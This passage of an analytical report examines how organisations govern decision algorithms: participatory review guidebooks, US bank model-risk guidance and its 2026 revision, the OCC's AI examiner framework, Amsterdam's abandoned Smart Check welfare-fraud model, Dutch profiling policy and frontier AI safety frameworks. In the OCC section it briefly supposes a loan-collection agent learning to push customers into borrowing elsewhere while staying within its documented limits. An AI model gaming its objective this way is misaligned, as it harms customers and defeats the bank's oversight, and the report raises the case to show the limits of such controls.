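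The researchers worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no. One of the best asks a team to imagine that its tool perfectly improves the outcome it targets, and to consider what new problems this might cause elsewhere. For instance, a child welfare agency that wants to reduce repeat reports of neglect might realise that its tool could do this by making families afraid to ask for help. An accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because it arises when the tool succeeds.

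An agency that uses the guidebook appoints a facilitator, who chooses topics and invites people to a workshop. The guidebook has too many questions for one meeting, so it recommends a shorter set, such as 19 of the 52 on goals. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any remaining tasks and the main counterarguments. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and takes anonymous comments online.

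Outsiders would learn more from this procedure than from the other two. A parent could read why an agency wanted a tool for screening reports of child abuse, what objections its social workers raised, and how the agency replied. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that the public stage needs more research to work well. They also note that the US doesn't require agencies to document such early discussions, so an agency that expects criticism can decline to use the guidebook.

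The workshop ends with a recommendation on whether to proceed, but it cannot stop a project. The researchers originally wanted everyone to agree before an agency went ahead. Participants told them this was impractical because people in different jobs have different values and goals. That seems right, and requiring consensus would also have let one stubborn manager block a good project. But without that requirement, leaders can proceed over the objections of the staff who know the work best, as long as the report lists those objections and a response.

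This matters because leaders sometimes propose bad ideas. One participant's leaders asked for a model to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The participant's team tried to "get them away from this" because the model would have produced many false alarms and investigations are very intrusive. A workshop would have given the team a place to object, and a published report would have made their objections harder to ignore.

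Frontline workers also disagreed about how to take part. One wanted attendance to be compulsory, so that busy staff wouldn't skip the meetings and leave them to a self-selected few. The same worker thought some colleagues would speak more freely in a separate session and could send their concerns to the main group in writing. The guidebook doesn't settle this, and an agency's choice could easily affect whether anyone challenges the manager who proposed the tool.

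The four agencies planned to try the guidebook in pilots. Kawakami and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only use would show how effective it was, and the project's website labels version 1 a work in progress. The case for the guidebook therefore rests on its design process, which is a good start but doesn't show that it leads to better decisions.

### Bringing in the people affected

Community advocates helped write the guidebook's questions, but the current version is for discussions among an agency's own staff. The public mostly gets involved when the report is published. One advocate said that when agencies put off consultation, people tend to give their feedback "but the tool is already created". Advocates also wanted agencies to pay community members for their time and tell them what came of their advice.

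*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes involving affected people sooner, when the problem itself is being defined. System dynamics models how the parts of a situation affect one another over time, often in loops. In the community-based version, as *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) explains, the people who live with a problem help to define it, build the model and decide which interventions to try first. Researchers have used this approach on problems including maternal and child health, food supply and alcohol abuse.

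If a hospital had done this before buying software to choose patients for extra care, a patient without a car might have pointed out that missed appointments would keep her spending, and therefore her score, low. The low score would then keep her out of the programme that might have helped her get to appointments. This loop shows what is wrong with predicting cost, and people can draw it without a trained model or any data.

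The approach is demanding for both the hospital and its patients. The hospital would have to find patients who are hard to reach for the same reasons they miss appointments, and give them enough support to argue with specialists about what counts as fair. Patients might also disagree among themselves, since a programme with limited places can't take everyone. The hospital would still decide whether to buy the software.

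## Bank supervision and the independent challenge of assumptions

Federal examiners look at how US banks manage their models, so banks have had less freedom than hospitals, which largely decide for themselves how hard to question the software they buy. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) advised banks to have people other than a model's developers examine its assumptions, with enough authority to get the model changed or rejected. NIST's Playbook cites this guidance, usually known as SR 11-7, but neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 gives a reviewer that much power over a model.

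The regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The new guidance keeps the principle of independent challenge but puts less pressure on banks to follow it. Both versions leave the business goal to the bank.

### Accurate models in the wrong place

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or misused. A model can be wrong because of bad data, a coding error or a false assumption. Misuse includes applying a model that works as designed to a product, market or decision its developers did not intend it for.

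Under SR 11-7, accuracy alone would not have been enough to defend the cost-prediction algorithm, since even an accurate cost model is risky if a hospital uses it to find the sickest patients. The Federal Reserve and OCC also expected banks to validate their own use of any model they bought. A bank in the hospital's position would have had to check whether the score suited its purpose, even if the seller had shown that the model was accurate.

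### Effective challenge

The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about changes. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The people who validate a model should generally have no part in developing or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. A bank can tie their pay to the quality of their criticism. They need technical skill and good knowledge of the business that uses the model. They also need explicit authority to challenge developers, and a manager with enough standing to get the problems they find fixed. The stakeholders at the telemedicine start-up had no such influence over its chief executive.

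The Federal Reserve and OCC recognized that a model's users may not challenge it effectively. A lending team that earns bonuses for making loans, for example, has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many, and may take a run of good results as proof that the model is sound. The agencies therefore advised banks to seek criticism from outside the line of business as well.

Validators first review a model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and construction. Developers should have evidence for every choice, including the underlying theory, key assumptions and data. Validators examine that evidence, do their own analysis and compare the model with alternative approaches. At CarCorp, validators would have had to compare classifying people by credit score with matching them to dealers.

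### Three assumptions in a credit model

Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on five-year car loans. Its developers train a model on past borrowers to predict whether a new borrower will fall 90 days behind on payments within the first year. The bank earns $1,000 if a borrower repays the loan and loses $9,000 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is 10%, so it approves anyone whose predicted risk is lower.

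The first assumption is that unemployment will stay low, as it was in the years the training records come from. If it doesn't, the model's predictions will be wrong. A validator would back-test the model, comparing its predictions with what happened in a period the developers hadn't used, and would also try it on a simulated recession. Suppose the risk of default doubles in a recession. An applicant with a predicted risk of 6% then has a true risk of 12%, and the loan goes from an expected profit of $400 to an expected loss of $200.

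A ranking measure such as AU-ROC might miss this completely, because if everyone's risk doubles, the order of applicants stays the same. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that some tests are better at checking ranking and others at checking absolute accuracy, and recommended using several. Once the validator has found the problem, the bank could lower its cutoff to a predicted risk of 5%, adjust the predictions upwards or stop using the model until the developers have fixed it.

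The bank also assumes that new applicants resemble its past borrowers. But its records cover only people it approved, and it now plans to advertise to people with short credit histories. The validator would compare new applicants with past borrowers and check the model against benchmarks, such as credit bureau data or another company's model. If the groups differ a lot, the bank could use the model only for applicants like its past borrowers and have loan officers decide on the rest while it collects more data.

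After launch, the validator would look at overrides, where a loan officer reverses the model's decision. If officers override the model often, or their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. A low override rate is less informative, because people may leave a model's errors uncorrected. Doctors at the hospital that used the cost-prediction algorithm corrected little of its error.

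Finally, the bank treats payment trouble in the first year as a proxy for losses over five years, so that it can assess the model without waiting five years. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted "early warning" measures for models with long horizons, but not as a substitute for testing over the full period. A validator could take loans from six or seven years ago and check whether first-year trouble predicted which ones lost money.

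If some of those loans had low payments for the first 18 months and the borrowers defaulted in the third year, the model would rate similar borrowers as safe. No single cutoff would fix that, because the model has learned to predict the wrong outcome. The developers would need a new target, such as losses over three years. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should bar a model with significant deficiencies, or tightly restrict its use, until they are resolved. If the flaws are too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model.

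### What applies since April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the three agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the old guidance's title and main ideas but is shorter and milder. Challengers still need expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change, and validators still assess conceptual soundness. It still states that an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

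| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences | Potential for adverse financial consequences |
| Proxies | Banks should identify, justify and document data proxies | No mention |
| Alternative approaches | Validation should include a comparison | Comparison is one of several possible tests |
| Challenge from users | Useful but often one-sided | Useful, with no warning about bias |
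| Use before validation | For cases where validation isn't feasible, such as a lack of data | Also for an urgent business need |
| Severe flaws | Reject the model | Consider adjusting or redeveloping it |

The removal of the line on proxies probably matters less than it seems. By "data proxies" the regulators may mainly have meant substitutes for missing data, such as another lender's records. Validators are still supposed to review key modelling choices and assumptions, which a determined validator could use to question a target variable. But a validator facing a reluctant lending team can no longer cite a specific instruction that proxies be justified.

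The bigger change is that, according to the Federal Reserve, non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* also reads the guidance as allowing criticism only when poor management is linked to one of those outcomes.

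Examiners also have less room to object early. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in August that the two agencies had directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* described this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation. Examiners may use the time saved on paperwork to look harder at models that could seriously damage a bank. But a poor target often shows up first as a documentation problem, when nobody can explain why the developers chose it, and it may take years to become a financial one.

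Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap policies that had raised the threshold for examiners to criticize banks. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

The April guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It covers the car-loan model but would not cover an AI agent that made the same loan decisions. That gap could soon matter. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) noted in May that banks were mainly using these systems for productivity and customer service, and that the OCC thought banks might consider extending their use to "material financial decisions".

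### The November 2026 framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. It mostly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. It creates no new expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may draw on its 16 components as they see fit and should concentrate on the uses that matter most.

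The first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists six things a bank may document before it deploys a system and after any material change, and examiners can look for each of them. The table applies them to a hypothetical agent that handles late car loan payments.

| What the bank may document | Example |
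|---|---|
| What the system is designed to do | Offer customers a delay of up to two months |
| What it is not designed to do | Change interest rates or cancel debt |
| Who or what may invoke it | Customers using the bank's app, and call-centre staff |
| Which data and systems it may access | Loan payment records, but no other accounts |
| Which actions it could take | Move a due date and send a confirmation |
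| When a person may need to review or suspend it | A customer disputes the debt |

These are useful limits for a system that can act by itself, and an examiner could compare them with what the agent has done. But they restrict what the agent may do without addressing why the bank wants it. If the bank judged the agent by how many customers paid the following month, the agent might learn to push people into borrowing elsewhere, which it could do without breaking any of the limits in the table.

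The second component, on risk, comes closer to the problem because it covers the consequences if a system's output or action is "not fit for purpose". Morrison Foerster lists the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed among the factors a bank could consider. The OCC also advises against judging risk by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

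The OCC places independent challenge, along with internal audit, under "assurance", the component meant to provide evidence that a system's controls continue to work. An examiner would therefore look for people outside the development team who check, for example, that the late-payment agent can't cancel debt. This seems narrower than effective challenge under SR 11-7, which was aimed at a model's assumptions.

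Some of the older approach remains in the component on model risk. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may find the existing validation principles instructive, but may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the system. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, but it sets no minimum.

### Goals, vendors and general-purpose models

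Even a powerful validator usually takes the business goal as given. Under the 2011 guidance, validation was meant to verify that models perform "in line with their design objectives and business uses". The validator of the car-loan model can show that first-year payment trouble predicts the bank's losses poorly. But a borrower who repays the loan by falling behind on rent counts as a success whichever target the bank uses. A validator who objected to that would be questioning the bank's business goal, and the guidance gives little support for that.

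The new definition of model risk makes this limit plainer. If the model wrongly refuses an applicant, the mistake counts as model risk only if it has financial consequences, and the guidance is concerned with risks to the bank. The old definition was broader, but its examples (financial loss, poor business decisions and a damaged reputation) were also about the bank. This focus is reasonable for regulators whose job is to keep banks sound, and banks must still obey the laws that protect borrowers. But it makes validation in banking a weaker example for a hospital or a welfare agency to follow, because the worst harm there often falls on people outside the organisation.

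Assumptions are also hard to challenge when a bank buys its model from a vendor. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to require evidence from vendors about a product's design, intended use, test results and limitations. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a bank may not get the code, data or methodology, but still calls for the bank to understand the model's design. A bank without these details can change one input at a time, compare the product with another model and track its own borrowers' outcomes. These checks can expose bad predictions, but they may not reveal which outcome the vendor trained the model to predict.

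General-purpose models are even harder to validate. Back-testing compares predictions with outcomes, but a model that summarises loan applications for an officer makes no prediction to compare. A validator could check each summary for errors, but an accurate summary can still omit that the applicant has just lost a job. The vendor may also update the model after the bank has tested it.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that a bank can validate a credit model before deployment because its behaviour "can be fully understood in advance". This is an overstatement, because a validator can work out what the car-loan model will predict for any applicant, but not how applicants will cope with the next recession.

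### Evidence that challenge changes models

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested a good test of whether validators have influence, which is to look for a pattern of cases where validation led a bank to change a model or how it used one. An examiner could apply this test by counting such cases in a bank's validation reports. Outsiders can't, because the reports go to managers, auditors and supervisors. There is little public evidence of how often validators get a model changed, let alone rejected.

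The regulators have seen many of these reports, and in 2026 they kept effective challenge while cutting much of the advice around it. This suggests they consider effective challenge worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that it works. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is more sceptical about the AI governance that companies are now building. It compares today's AI committees with the risk committee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which existed on paper but wasn't designed to challenge anyone. The comparison is a good reason to judge challenge by the number of models changed rather than the number of committees, though it doesn't show that bank validators are equally weak.

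Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported in March that risk managers saw the US replacing supervisors with banks' own auditors and feared for the independence of the reviews. SR 11-7 already gave internal auditors the job of checking that effective challenge was taking place. But they work for the bank, so relying on them leaves fewer outsiders able to see whether validators ever change anything, and such changes may become harder to count.

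## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Banks keep their validation reports private, but Amsterdam let journalists study Smart Check, an abandoned model that the city had built to choose which welfare applications to investigate. From 2019 the city followed almost all the usual advice on responsible AI: it left out sensitive data, tested for bias, paid for an outside review and consulted welfare recipients. In 2023 it tried the model on real applicants, found it biased and no better than caseworkers, and ended the project. Twenty months earlier, a council representing welfare recipients had asked the city to stop, mostly for reasons that had little to do with how well the model worked.

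Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main account, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first appeared in MIT Technology Review. The data analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

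### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) puts the cost of compensation so far at more than €9 billion.

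Part of the problem was the definition of fraud. *Principes voor profilering* (2026) traces how it widened. The report is by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination that parliament set up partly in response to the scandal. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, wanted to reserve the word for deliberate deceit. In 2013 the government instead equated fraud with any culpable failure to provide the right information, so people who had made honest mistakes faced large fines and repayments. Officials also used nationality, including dual nationality, to decide whom to check.

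Amsterdam had already used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated applicants' education, neighbourhood, gender and parenthood as risk factors. By October 2020, council members wanted to know how the city prevented bias in handling welfare applications, according to a letter from the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Rotterdam later suspended a similar system after Lighthouse Reports found it biased against groups including women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers.

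### From preventing debt to "investigation-worthy"

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit. Payments may be late in the meantime. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

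Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it did investigate. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people from going into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

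The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which the city determined from 3,400 past investigations. This is only loosely related to debt. An application with a missing document and one that conceals a savings account might both count as investigation-worthy, but only the second is likely to leave the applicant with a large bill. The amount an applicant would later have to repay might have matched the goal more closely, if the city had the records.

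The city also admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so the model was partly learning investigators' opinions. The Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam was one of the groups the city consulted. Its director, Sennay Ghebreab, told the journalists that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that this group commits more fraud.

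The training data also covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases carried the "investigation-worthy" label, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population. The abandoned coeliac disease model had a similar flaw: it was trained on patients who already looked ill but was meant for everyone. Amsterdam could have avoided this problem by investigating a random sample of applications, but that would have put more innocent people through an investigation.

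### A transparent model and many reviewers

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity, but knew that the remaining inputs might still correlate with it.

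*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms called the Algorithm Register, records assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes training and written instructions to stop staff from trusting the model too much. One enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and someone from another department would make the final decision.

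The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. That is more outside scrutiny than the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have required.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had to choose among several measures of fairness, which Lighthouse Reports illustrates with figures for the original model.

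| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | What share of those flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | What share of people whose applications were fine does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |

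The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The measures are linked because the false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. For non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% gives 17.68%. If the city lowered that to the Dutch figure of 13.70% while still flagging 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, only about 26% of those flags could be wrong, compared with nearly 40% for Dutch applicants. A flag would then be much stronger evidence against a non-Dutch applicant than against a Dutch one, which a Dutch applicant could reasonably call unfair.

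A change to a model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. But if two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no model that wrongly flags anyone can be equal on all four measures. The city had to decide which kind of unfairness mattered most, and it could not settle that by testing.

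### Bias before and after the correction

By the city's chosen measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

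To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to investigation-worthy cases involving people with a non-Western nationality and more to those involving people with a Western one, and did the reverse for cases that hadn't needed investigating. Nationality was not an input to the model, but the reweighting weakened the link the model had learned between investigation-worthiness and other characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share.

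In tests, the correction removed nearly all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the city did not try to correct the bias against men. It also had not checked for bias against parents, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

Researchers reduced the cost-prediction algorithm's bias by choosing a better target for it to predict. Amsterdam kept its target and adjusted the weights until one measure of fairness was nearly even across groups. This could offset some of the prejudice in the old labels without identifying which labels were wrong.

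### The live pilot

Amsterdam used Smart Check to screen nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but the Algorithm Register lists April to July. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city couldn't compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications.

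In both accounts, the pilot went badly. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating, and its bias had returned in the opposite direction.

| Stage | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
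| Model after correction, in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
| Same model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases needed investigating, so a cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra flags. The city could have raised the cutoff.

The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the correction may not have carried over to new cases. The measured bias could also have changed because different staff judged the flags, or because staff judged them more or less strictly, even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The city counted a flag as wrong when its staff decided that the application didn't need investigating, and it had already acknowledged that such decisions were subjective.

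Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for Amsterdam, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted more time to refine it, perhaps another 12 months.

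The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. City council members never learned the exact cost. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, recalled a colleague discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person.

### What the welfare recipients rejected

The Participation Council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City employees first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. The council's feedback led the city to use fewer inputs and to leave out age.

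But in March 2022 the council wrote that the Smart Check experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council stopped taking part in the project.

The council objected before the city had its first test results in May, so it was not responding to the bias those results revealed. Members did fear discrimination, and one of them, Anke van der Vliet, later said this was among their reasons for opposing the pilot. But their argument about proportion would apply even to an unbiased model, because if 3% of applicants commit fraud, 97 of every 100 people the model scores have committed none.

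The city could answer that the 3% figure counts only fraud, whereas the model also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, and that caseworkers already judged every applicant. This is a fair reply to the claim that Smart Check introduced suspicion into the process. It is a weaker defence of adding a score, because the council also distrusted the existing process. When asked about discrimination by caseworkers, van der Vliet said the council had always known about it.

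The council and other advocates wanted the city to deal with different problems. Benefits hadn't kept up with the cost of living, recipients had to document every life change that might affect their eligibility, and they felt the city distrusted them. A more accurate model for choosing whom to investigate would have done little about these problems.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems, objected on similar grounds. He told the journalists that the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to what was "fundamentally a bad idea". He also warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. He suggested that the city instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

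Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists Smart Check among its examples of citizen participation. The entry credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, but leaves out that the council asked the city to stop.

### The case for trying

The officials who supported Smart Check had a serious argument. The existing process led to many needless investigations, which Bodaar said had "wrongly harassed people". Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, so a narrower selection looked like an improvement. Caseworkers were biased too, and the city could adjust and retest a model more easily than change a whole department's habits.

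In October 2023, a few weeks before the pilot ended, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) defended the use of algorithms in general, arguing that giving them up entirely was neither possible nor desirable. It cited uses such as spotting debt problems early and checking parking payments by scan car. The parking example does little to support Smart Check, because deciding whether an application is investigation-worthy requires judgement, unlike checking a record of payment.

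Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to a process with its own biases. Those biases are a good reason to fix the caseworkers' screening, but not necessarily to replace it with a model. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times.

The Pulitzer Center article also raises the possibility that the pilot succeeded, because the city tested a new approach carefully, found that it didn't work and dropped it before it could affect many more people. The team had known from the start that it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias. It measured the right things to tell whether it had, and the official in charge acted on the results. Few of the procedures described in earlier sections have such a clear public example of a bad result ending a project.

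The city also let the journalists check its work. It gave them code and several versions of the model, and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The journalists had to trust the totals it sent back. The city couldn't reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the results.

All this is good evidence that careful testing can reveal a model's failures, but weaker evidence that the city examined its reasons for building the model. If the pilot had shown equal error rates and better accuracy, the city would presumably have continued, and the Participation Council's main objection would have been just as strong.

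Nobody who disputed the premise had the power to stop the project. The Participation Council could only advise, and the elected city council learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. IJmker said members were "being informed" and not asked to vote. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions it had never settled in policy, such as when profiling is justified.

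The city also had limited control over the goal. After the investigation came out, a city spokesperson said Amsterdam had tried to trust people who made mistakes, but that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". If so, the best way to keep people out of debt may have been to change the repayment rules, which only the national government could do.

### Dutch profiling policy in 2026

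In *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026), the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch state commission, addressed whether public bodies should use data-driven profiling at all, a question Amsterdam hadn't settled. It called on the government to halt its current uses of such profiling and limit any further spread. It argued that public bodies often present profiling as a technical choice when it is a normative one, and often adopt it without any explicit democratic decision on whether it is desirable. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reported the related criticism that political debate after a scandal tends to focus on the incident and not on whether profiling is appropriate at all.

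Ghebreab, who had warned about Smart Check's training data, co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report. In the UvA interview *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), he said that nobody had convincingly shown profiling to be effective and that governments define success too narrowly, as catching more fraudsters. If the government still wants to use profiling, he thinks it should first have to prove that it works and doesn't discriminate.

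The commission recommends random checks, or checking everyone, as alternatives. Ghebreab said research shows that random sampling is at least as effective as profiling, but Amsterdam's figures make this look doubtful for finding fraud there. A random check of 100 applications would find about three fraudulent ones, whereas caseworkers' referrals uncovered some kind of problem in nearly half of investigations. The figures count different things, but the gap is large. The better argument for random checks is that they don't single out any group. Checking everyone is just as even-handed, but it can be intrusive, as Amsterdam's old home visits showed.

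The commission's report also describes a dispute in a working group drafting a national technical agreement on profiling algorithms. The majority accepted that a profile that indirectly disadvantages an ethnic group could, in theory, have an objective justification. Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete replied that government risk profiling never has such a justification in practice, and didn't want the agreement to allow for one. More detailed technical guidance would not resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether some profiles should exist.

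Amnesty went further in June and called for a ban on government risk profiling (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). In a parliamentary motion that month, Beckerman asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations, arguing that frameworks and restrictions on profiling often provide too little counterweight in practice (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). Parliament rejected the motion on 16 June (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, 2026).

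In May the home affairs minister declined to make public bodies use the commission's discrimination test, in which staff examine their own processes over four group sessions. The minister argued that the test was too new and that making it compulsory could weaken its effect. DutchNews reported that about 40 bodies had used the test in six months and that the ministry would spend more than €4.3 million on encouraging others to use it.

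In October, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that the national framework for government algorithms was often unknown or too complex, and that entries in the public Algorithm Register were incomplete. Smart Check's entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists better performance than staff as one of its advantages, although the pilot contradicted this.

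Another Dutch algorithm is also meant to prevent debt, Smart Check's stated goal, but it isn't used to choose people to investigate. Since 2022 the national benefits agency has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them a personal adviser. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), more than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm. But the agency hasn't registered the algorithm. In 2025 the national audit office warned that information parents shared with their advisers could end up in fraud investigations, because colleagues who looked for abuse could read the advisers' notes.

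## Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

People in Amsterdam could argue about whether Smart Check was worth doing because it had a single job. The largest AI developers sell models that write software, tutor students and summarise contracts, and they can't list everything their customers will try. Their risk policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, therefore start with a few kinds of catastrophe rather than a purpose. The developer works out which abilities a model would need to contribute to each catastrophe, and describes the extra safeguards it will add if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

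This is a reasonable way to deal with weapons and cyberattacks. But the developers mostly assume that they should keep building more capable models, that they have listed the right dangers, and that their tests reveal what a model can do. By late 2026, the last assumption was visibly in doubt.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six others had made the same promise but not kept it. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. What counts as a violation is still unclear.

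### How the frameworks work

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers its AI lab DeepMind, has the most detailed procedure. Google first traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level", the minimum set of abilities the model would need to enable that harm. According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (2026), a model reaches this level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures this help against what they could do without generative AI.

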